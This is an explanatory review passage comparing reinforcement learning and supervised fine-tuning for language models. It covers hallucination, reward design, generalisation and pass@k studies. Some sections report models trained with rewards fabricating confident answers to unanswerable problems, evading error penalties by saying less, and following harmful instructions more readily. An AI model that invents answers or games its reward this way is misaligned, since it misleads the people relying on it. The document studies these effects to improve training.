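Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can teach this skill in a setting where SFT on perfect solutions does not. They model reasoning as a search for a route through a graph. The route starts at a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of K pairs of points. L parallel edges join the two points in each pair, and a single edge leads to the next pair. The policy chooses each step based only on the previous step, without seeing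 the target. After pretraining, it is equally likely to choose any edge at its current point, including the one it just took.

SFT on shortest routes trains the policy to keep going forwards almost every time it is already moving forwards. A shortest route contains no backward steps, so the loss has no term for a policy that is facing backwards, and its probabilities in that case stay as pretraining left them. When the policy retreats from a dead end, it has, in each pair, one edge that leads on towards the fork and L edges that lead back towards the dead end. With L = 5, it turns round five times in six and runs all the way back to the same dead end.

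RLVR gives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for the length of the route. Early in training, a policy facing backwards in the middle of a branch may be returning from a dead end or may have made a pointless U-turn on the way to the target, so the signal for backward steps is mixed and the average gradient can favour turning round. As forward steps become reliable, the U-turns disappear. A policy facing backwards is then nearly always returning from a dead end, and the gradient favours carrying on to the fork.

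The RLVR policy needs on the order of W × K steps to find a target, while the SFT policy needs on the order of W × L^K. In a simulation with W = K = 15 and L = 5, the RLVR policy settled at 900 steps. For the SFT policy, L^K alone is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Before fine-tuning, the policy is a plain random walk, which by the standard formula needs about 50,000 steps on this graph, so a policy fine-tuned on flawless solutions needs far more steps than one with no fine-tuning.

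Two further results by Wei and Kim limit what we can conclude about real models. The SFT policy needs only about W × K × L steps if a separate program stops it from repeating a step, which shrinks the exponential gap to a factor of L. The policy in the proof has no memory, but a language model can read everything it has written and could avoid some repeated steps without such a program. Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the RLVR policy's routes, including the dead ends, teaches backtracking just as well. So the SFT policy lacked the skill because its demonstrations contained no dead ends. Textbook solutions also leave out dead ends, and on-policy training supplies them without anyone having to write out failed attempts.

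### Learning from rejected answers

Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural-language processing, argues in an essay on RLHF that a learner who sees only correct examples depends on whoever selects them. Someone shown the numbers 4, 8 and 12 cannot tell whether the rule is "multiples of four" or "even numbers". A learner who can propose 6 and be told it is wrong can rule out "even numbers", even with a careless or hostile teacher, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" for any method in which an outside scorer judges the model's own answers, whatever algorithm then updates the weights.

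SFT supplies some negative evidence, because when there are many representative demonstrations, an answer's absence from them is evidence against it. If thousands of representative examples are all multiples of four, the rule is unlikely to be "even numbers". Goldberg's argument therefore matters most when demonstrations are few or badly chosen.

Explicit negative examples don't require reinforcement learning either, since every pair in a DPO data set contains a rejected answer. But the rejected answers come from whichever models or people produced the data, and may not include the mistakes the policy makes now. The three-answer example of Song and colleagues is an extreme case. Rejected answers also become less useful during training, since lowering the probability of an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing corrects nothing.

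In the summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues, online and offline training both used rejected answers, so their presence cannot explain why online training did better. On-policy training can also work without negative examples, since REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 learns only from correct answers. The benefit comes from judging the policy's current answers. Experiments on forgetting also point to on-policy data, rather than negative examples, as the source of the benefit.

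### Doing better than the demonstrator

Imitation trains a model to match its demonstrator. Foster and colleagues measure a learner by how far it falls short of the expert, and their theorems hold even if the expert is bad. With unlimited data, SFT makes the demonstrator's mistakes as often as the demonstrator does. Training on a reward can take a model past the demonstrator's level, because people can often recognise an answer better than any they could write. InstructGPT's reward scale sets the average score of the human demonstrations to zero, so any policy with a positive average has surpassed the demonstrators, at least as measured by the reward model.

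A model that imitates its demonstrators can sometimes do better than they do. Suppose that demonstrators get a question right 60% of the time and scatter their errors over many wrong answers. A perfect imitator that samples from its distribution is also right 60% of the time, but one that always gives its most probable answer is right every time. This fails when demonstrators share an error, because if 60% of them believe the same falsehood, the most probable answer is false.

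Filtering the demonstrations also lifts SFT above the average demonstrator, as in Qin and Springenberg's two-lever example. But somebody has to judge which demonstrations to keep, and a reward supplies the same kind of judgement. That judgement is what lets a model surpass its teachers, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to use it.

How much the model improves depends on how well the judge can evaluate its answers. If labelers cannot tell a correct proof from one that only looks correct, training on their choices will make the model's proofs more convincing but not necessarily more correct. Improvement also depends on the quality of the demonstrations, because good ones leave the model less room to improve on them, and developers now put much effort into curating them.

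### How demonstrations might teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and first author of the PPO paper, gave a different argument in a 2023 talk, which concerns hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false statements as fact. Goldberg's essay develops this argument.

According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman pictures a pretrained model as containing a store of linked facts, roughly a graph, and fine-tuning as learning a procedure that operates on this store. If a training example is a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the store contains the answer, SFT reinforces looking it up. If the question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the store doesn't contain it, the supplied answer, *Solo*, is still true, but the procedure that fits the example is to produce something of the right kind whether or not the store contains it.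 The opposite error is also possible, since training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has stored teaches it to withhold knowledge.

The people who write demonstrations don't know which facts the model has learned, so they can't avoid teaching it to guess when it doesn't know an answer or to abstain when it does. Copying a stronger model has the same problem. The stronger model answers or refuses based on its own knowledge, so a smaller model that imitates it will guess at answers only the stronger model knows and may refuse questions it could have answered.

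Training with a reward on the model's own answers avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to know what the model knows. Invented answers are mostly wrong and score badly over time, while answers drawn from the model's stored knowledge are mostly right. Goldberg concludes that for questions of fact SFT "teaches the model to lie" and that training with a reward is necessary. He says this argument provably holds, though the essay contains no proof.

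Neither of them considers reward training sufficient on its own, because a reward can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it. Both propose using SFT first to teach the model to say it, then using the reward to teach the model when to do so.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

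p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. With c = 0 the threshold is zero, and the best policy always guesses. If abstaining earns some amount a instead of nothing, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c).

Schulman's argument thus depends on c, and the usual rewards don't set it well. The common verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else has c = 0. A reward model learned from comparisons has no explicit c. The Decoder reports Schulman's reservation that such a model predicts which of two answers people prefer but doesn't give a good measure of how much better it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how much harm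 a false answer does. Labelers may also be unable to check a claim, in which case they reward what sounds right. If they prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know" more than half the time, c is negative and guessing always earns a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

### Tests of the SFT half

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether unknown facts in SFT data cause the harm that Schulman predicted. They used Google's PaLM 2-S, now several generations old, and short questions built from Wikidata. They put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers each time. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

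The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after five to ten passes, the model had fitted few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm, but they did more when training continued. On a data set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, test accuracy was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. Across all the runs, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts the model had fitted, including on types of question absent from the training data.

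This confirms the prediction but doesn't establish the mechanism. When the training set held only unknown facts, accuracy fell even on test questions that the pretrained model could reliably answer, from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model that had only learned to guess when it lacked an answer should still have got these right, so the drop looks more like damage to recall. This fits a finding from earlier work, reported in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

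Gekhman and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no reward. They fine-tuned the model as before, but used "I don't know" as the answer to the half of the training questions that it could not already answer.

| Result on test questions, early stopping | Original answers | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 100% | 58.7% |
| Right, of those answered | 43.0% | 61.8% |
| Right, of all questions | 43.0% | 36.3% |
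| Wrong, of all questions | 57.0% | 22.4% |

Training on the relabelled data cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered correct ones by about seven points. With the reward above, the second model scores higher whenever c exceeds about 0.19. So SFT can teach a model to abstain at roughly the right moments, contrary to Goldberg's claim that only a reward can. His argument assumes that nobody knows what the model knows, but the experiment estimated this by asking the model many times and checking the answers. Judging the model's own answers is essential here too, but the judgements can be used to label SFT data as well as to set a reward.

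### Tests of the reward half

Whether reward training reduces false statements depends on the reward, much as the arithmetic predicts. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement fine-tuning could cut the models' refusal rate by more than 80%, and the models gave confident, invented solutions instead. If every training problem has an answer and a refusal earns nothing, c is zero and declining never earns more than answering. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored most of the appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

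*TruthRL* (2025) instead changes the reward, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for an incorrect answer, which is the case c = 1. The effect of the middle value is easy to see in GRPO. Suppose the model samples four answers to a question beyond its knowledge, two wrong and two "I don't know". If the reward treats both kinds as failures, all four get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-valued reward, the abstentions have an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1.

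*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and finds, across several models and data sets, that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. If the reward is too high, a model can stop making the attempts from which it could have learned to solve a problem. By the threshold formula, when c = 0 and abstaining earns 0.3, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem does best to abstain.

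Longer answers are harder to reward because most of them mix true and false statements. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not harm its other abilities. In long answers, though, models avoided false statements by including less information. A reward that only subtracts for errors encourages this, because a model can avoid the penalty by asserting nothing. The paper's countermeasures balance factual accuracy against the quality of the response, so that leaving out true statements also lowers the reward.

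## How the two methods generalise in experiments

Researchers test generalisation by training a model on one set of prompts and then testing it on prompts that differ in a planned way. Results with human-preference rewards should be considered separately from results with verifiable rewards, because the answer people prefer may not be correct.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. It compared the pretrained models with SFT models and with InstructGPT models, which had also gone through PPO. Labelers judged answers to prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, and to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The labelers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest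 GPT-3. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

The comparison did not match the two methods on data or computation. The PPO model learned from the labelers' rankings as well as their demonstrations, and training it took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 4.9 for SFT. If the labelers had spent their ranking time on more demonstrations, the SFT model might also have improved. The source of the demonstrations mattered too. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred these models to the SFT model less than 30% of the time, even though the SFT model had learned from only 13,000 prompts.

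OpenAI measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Separately trained models graded the answers. The table gives percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models. "PPO-ptx" is PPO with some pretraining text mixed into its training, the version OpenAI called InstructGPT.

| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
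| Question after six examples: true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Question after six examples: true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Told to answer "I have no comment" unless certain: true | 57.0 | 66.5 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| Told to answer "I have no comment" unless certain: true and informative | 22.6 | 25.7 | 38.2 | 49.4 |

SFT did not make the model less truthful, although Goldberg's argument suggests it would. SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers after the six examples, but almost all of the increase came from answers that gave no information. Under PPO, nearly every true answer was also informative. But the improvement depended on model size. At 1.3 billion parameters, PPO-ptx gave true answers 29.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3 (31.2%) or SFT (32.4%).

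OpenAI also counted hallucinations in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Made-up information appeared in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Because InstructGPT was trained with both demonstrations and a reward, comparing it with GPT-3 does not separate their effects.

Some of InstructGPT's behaviour went well beyond its training data, which was over 96% English. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 wrote more story assignments. Ouyang and colleagues chose such examples by hand and used them to compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3. They did include SFT in a toxicity test. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive text, the largest PPO model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.43, against 0.26 for SFT and 0.29 for GPT-3.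 PPO had apparently strengthened a general tendency to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

PPO also made the models worse on public benchmarks of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense reasoning (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this decline an "alignment tax" and warns that developers are less likely to adopt a safety technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about. OpenAI reduced the decline on every benchmark by adding the pretraining loss on ordinary text to the PPO objective, using eight times as many pretraining examples as PPO answers. HellaSwag rose above GPT-3's level, while DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below it. The change had little effect on labelers' preferences. Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model,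 even a coefficient 100 times the default failed to restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it sharply lowered the reward.

### Preference rewards on shifted inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on inputs that differed from the training data. The RLHF models generalised better, especially when the difference was large, but their answers were less varied. The survey by Chaudhari and colleagues likewise describes RLHF models as generalising well to new prompts while concentrating probability on a few likely answers.

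The two findings may be connected. When an evaluation samples one answer per prompt, a policy that reliably gives its best answer scores higher than one that spreads its probability across good and mediocre answers. Part of RLHF's lead could therefore come from concentrating probability on its best answers rather than from handling unfamiliar inputs better. But concentration alone would not explain why the lead grows as the inputs become less familiar.

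### Card games and street navigation

The best-known comparison with verifiable rewards is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, and two tasks whose rules could change between training and test.

In GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt stated, and every hand included at least one of these cards. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real streets, choosing an action at each point. It had to give compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Chu and colleagues ran both tasks in a text version and a version with images. They also tested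 changes in appearance alone. For GeneralPoints, they trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. For V-IRL, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities.

After initial SFT, one copy of the model continued with SFT on expert answers and another with PPO. A program computed the PPO reward. In the card game, for example, a correct equation earned 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong total lost 1, and one with numbers not on the cards lost 2. The table gives results on the changed tasks, in per cent. For new direction words, the navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

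| Changed task | Shared starting point | After RL | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new face-card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new face-card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

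RL improved the score in every row, and further SFT lowered it. The gains from RL varied a good deal, with only three or four points added on the new face-card values. In navigation with images and new direction words, the model got 45% of single steps right but completed no more than 1% of whole routes. The largest gain, in new cities, was a rise from 3 to 14 routes out of 18.

In the card game with images, RL also made the model better at recognising the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. SFT did badly on this version even under the training rules, and ten further runs with other learning rates, or with parts of the network frozen, did not fix the problem.

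RL worked only from a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the program could not extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful, because RL could not restore the performance of a checkpoint that had overfitted to the training rule and got less than 1% of steps right under the new one. The need for SFT depends on the base model, and Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained a different one successfully without it.

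### How fair the comparison was

In the card game, the RL model could make up to five attempts at a problem and got a message from the checking program after each failure, while the SFT data paired each problem with one perfect answer. Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts while keeping computation fixed. RL raised the score on the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and 0.48 with one. The gains from RL thus came largely from repeated attempts with feedback, but the feedback doesn't explain why SFT's score fell below the starting point.

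To test whether the data caused the decline, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on transcripts that contained mistakes and the program's messages. Performance on the new rule still declined, and they concluded that SFT itself causes the memorisation. But the attempts in those transcripts varied while the rule stayed the same, so the model could still fit them without using the part of the prompt that gives the value of a king.

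The main comparison gave RL and SFT the same estimated total computation. Chu and colleagues estimate that, in the card game, RL uses about twice as much computation to generate and process answers as to train on them. SFT doesn't need this extra computation, so it trains on roughly three times as many tokens. If SFT first learns the task and then overfits to one rule, the additional training takes the SFT model further past its best point before it is compared with the RL model.

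### Ignoring an instruction that never changes

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In most cases, accuracy under changed instructions rose briefly during SFT and then fell to almost zero.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the models could still solve the puzzles but were no longer following the instructions. In training, the Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". Lin and colleagues then instructed Qwen to answer with the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Its success rate was zero when they scored its answers by the numbers, but 93% when they scored them by the old words, close to its 98% on the original task. Qwen had kept its skill at Sokoban but ignored the new names. The fall from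 80.8% to 1.3% in Chu and colleagues' text navigation may have the same cause, because a model that keeps answering "north" when the prompt allows only "left" and "right" gets almost every step wrong.

Lin and colleagues then changed the SFT data. They replaced the four command words with random words in each training example, varied the stated values of the face cards, and replaced bare answers with reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written out before the answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen, in per cent. The column for renamed commands averages three sets of names, and the last column shows results for the same rule change that Chu and colleagues tested.

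| Training | Sokoban as trained | Sokoban, renamed commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 9 | 7 |
| SFT, reasoning traces | 100 | 58 | 28 | 86 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 98 | 40 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 67 | 10 | 80 |

Varied prompts let SFT handle renamed commands but did not help it with harder puzzles. Reasoning traces helped with both, and on the card game SFT with reasoning traces outperformed RL even without varied prompts. The results for Llama were similar, except that when a hand had five cards instead of four, RL solved 37% of the problems and the best SFT recipe solved 23%.

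These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace RL. Lin and colleagues generated the reasoning traces with Qwen3-8B, a newer model that they had first trained with RL on each task, and kept only its correct solutions. The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama solved 43% of Sokoban puzzles under the training conditions after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on traces. The models trained with RL saw only the standard instructions, so in the row with both changes, SFT also had the advantage of more varied prompts.

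### Changing the loss or turning demonstrations into a reward

Other work keeps the same demonstrations but changes how training uses them. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies dynamic fine-tuning and importance-weighted SFT as attempts to improve SFT with ideas from RL. Dynamic fine-tuning made large gains over ordinary SFT when both training and testing used mathematics, but these gains don't show whether a reweighted loss would keep a model paying attention to changed instructions.

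Lin and colleagues tested a different change to the loss, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It performed better than answer-only SFT when the instructions changed, but helped less than varied prompts did, and it could slightly reduce accuracy on the original task and on harder puzzles. The penalty preserves more of the model's earlier tendency to follow instructions, whereas varied prompts train the model to apply that tendency in the new task.

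*RLSR* (2025) uses the SFT data as a source of reward. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and an embedding model rewards each one according to how similar its meaning is to that of the supplied answer. RLSR outperformed SFT on tests of instruction following. Both methods used the same demonstrations, so RLSR's lead did not come from additional human data. It may come partly from the embedding model, which gives credit for a good paraphrase, while the SFT loss does not. This reward is neither a human preference nor a verifiable reward, because nobody compares the answers and no program checks whether they are right.

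### Matching the number of sampled answers

In most comparisons, SFT trains on one answer to each question while RL trains on many. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the resulting gap in generalisation in vision-language models by filtering the SFT data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead matched the amounts of data and found that SFT generalised better than RL, the reverse of the usual result.

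Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from DAPO, a public data set, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve other tasks, including science, planning and multilingual reasoning. RL with GRPO raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they first used one correct answer per problem, taken either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the model they had just trained with RL. Both versions did about as well as RL in mathematics, averaging 50.3 and 51.3, but trailed it on the other tasks. The answers from Qwen3-14B gave the worse result there, although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model.

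Some of that deficit looks like another failure to follow instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, compared with 45.7% after RL. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model is probably giving its answers in a form that the scoring program can't read, rather than having lost its knowledge.

RL had generated eight answers per problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT data step by step to match.

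- About 10,000 examples, one for each problem that RL had solved at least once, gave better results outside mathematics than the original set of roughly 15,000. Leaving out problems beyond the model's reach apparently helped, which fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that training on unknown facts does damage.
- About 39,000 examples, matching the number of correct answers that RL had produced for each problem, brought SFT to just below RL.
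- About 138,000 examples, matching all of RL's answers, right and wrong, brought SFT level with RL or slightly above it. This also matched the computation spent on gradients.

When Hou and colleagues then drew 90% of the 138,000 answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT generalised better than RL.

Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of scale to rare solution methods. They used another model, Qwen3-32B, to label the methods in the training answers and identified 138, most of them rare. Larger data sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used these methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them. Hou and colleagues also prove, for a simplified transformer, that SFT generalises worse than RL when its training data cover too few methods, but can match RL when the data cover enough.

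Surprisingly, imitating about 98,000 wrong answers helps. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers still contain correct intermediate steps. Where the answers come from the RL-trained model, another, simpler explanation is that the new model is copying one that already generalised well. Showing that SFT does not need RL would require the same number of answers, all from models that had never been trained with a reward.

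When SFT and RL start from the same model and use the same problems and number of sampled answers, SFT does no worse than RL in this setting, either in mathematics or on the other tasks. The methods still differ in where their data come from, since the best SFT mixture needs a finished RL run to supply most of its answers.

For human-preference rewards, the evidence suggests the opposite. The closest to a matched comparison is the summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues, in which online training kept its lead over offline training. But neither method was SFT on demonstrations, and the test used the same kind of forum posts as the training.

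## Whether reward training adds abilities or selects among existing ones

In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, the policy trained with GRPO never solved about a third of its training problems, so it learned nothing from them. SFT can train on a worked solution to any problem, even if the model could not have found it. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reward training therefore only selects among abilities a model already has.

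### The sampling limit

Reward training can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of n samples contains at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the policy samples 16 answers per prompt and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, about 1.6% of groups contain a correct answer, so a pass through 10,000 prompts yields about 159 such groups. If the chance is 1 in a million, about 0.0016% of groups contain a correct answer, and the policy needs about six passes on average to produce one.

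SFT has no such limit, because someone else supplies the answer. An answer that the model would give once in a million attempts adds 13.8 nats to the loss, and training immediately starts to raise its probability.

This limit can shift, however, because p changes as the policy trains on other prompts. If training on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a correct answer appears in about 15% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that standard RL gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues for using a curriculum to overcome this.

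Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every answer has a probability above zero, so no training method adds an answer that the model could never have given. The practical test is whether training makes a correct answer likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the usual measure of the range of problems a model can solve. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, averaged over the questions in a test, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it indicates which problems the model can solve at all, but a high score doesn't make the model useful by itself, because someone still has to pick out the right answer.

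The ranking of two models by pass@k can reverse as k grows. Suppose a test has two questions and the starting model solves each of them 10% of the time. After RL, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. RL has raised pass@1 from 10% to 45%, but the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 50%. The starting model has the higher pass@k from seven samples onward, and its pass@k is above 99% at fifty.

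Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with copies trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The tests ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024). The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at k = 128.

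In a further run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. On AIME 2024, the starting model could also solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model could. The starting model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently, and that the starting model limits what the trained model can solve.

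Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 beat its starting model at both small and large k. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns learned from R1. But R1 was also trained with RL, and the comparison does not show whether R1 got those patterns from pretraining or from reward training.

### Lucky guesses

A model can get a final answer right by chance, and this becomes more likely with more samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 12% chance of finding the right one in 128 attempts, 64% in 1,024 and 99.97% in 8,192.

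Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count a sample as correct only if both its written reasoning and its answer are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version of it and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. The RL-trained model scored higher on this measure at every k up to 1,024.

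They explain the result with a theorem about GRPO. Its main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 10% of a policy's attempts use sound reasoning. Those attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the others 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.27, and the expected advantage is about 1.4 for sound attempts and −0.16 for unsound ones. GRPO thus favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The theorem explains how RL makes sound reasoning more common when the policy already produces it sometimes, but it doesn't show that RL can create reasoning that the policy never samples.

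Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were five of six and four of six. The starting models also caught up on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because code that passes all its unit tests is rarely a guess. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RL-trained model kept its lead on a newer edition of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Luck probably inflates the scores of starting models at very large k, especially on AIME, but it can't explain the whole crossover.

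### Longer training

Nvidia researchers responded differently in 2025 with ProRL, a recipe for prolonged RL. According to Wen and colleagues, they suspected that earlier runs had stayed within one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. They applied GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and reset the reference model from time to time so that training could continue. They reported new reasoning patterns, particularly in subjects where the starting model was weak, but acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

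Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, compared the ProRL model with its base model question by question, taking up to 16,384 samples for each. On a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of samples.

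Out of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics. It failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Some of these changes are chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts will solve it in some tests and not in others. But chance alone is unlikely to produce losses so much larger than gains. Wu and colleagues also found a net loss for each of the other RL-trained models in their main comparison, although the loss was very small for most of those with 7 billion parameters or more.

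They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows pass@256 as a percentage.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After SFT | After RL (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

With a single attempt on Minerva, RL scored 40.8% and SFT scored 36.0%. Both methods used the same problems, but only SFT had worked solutions. One would expect this result from the sampling limit.

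### Combining known skills

A model may be able to carry out every step of a problem without ever solving the whole problem. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine such steps, using functions that transform a string of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, g(f(cat)) is "ttac". The model first learned the single functions by ordinary next-token training, then practised combinations with RL. It learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including some with more functions than any in its RL training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

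Yuan and colleagues add on their project page that RL on single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that the pass@k crossover appears only on tasks where the starting model already does well.

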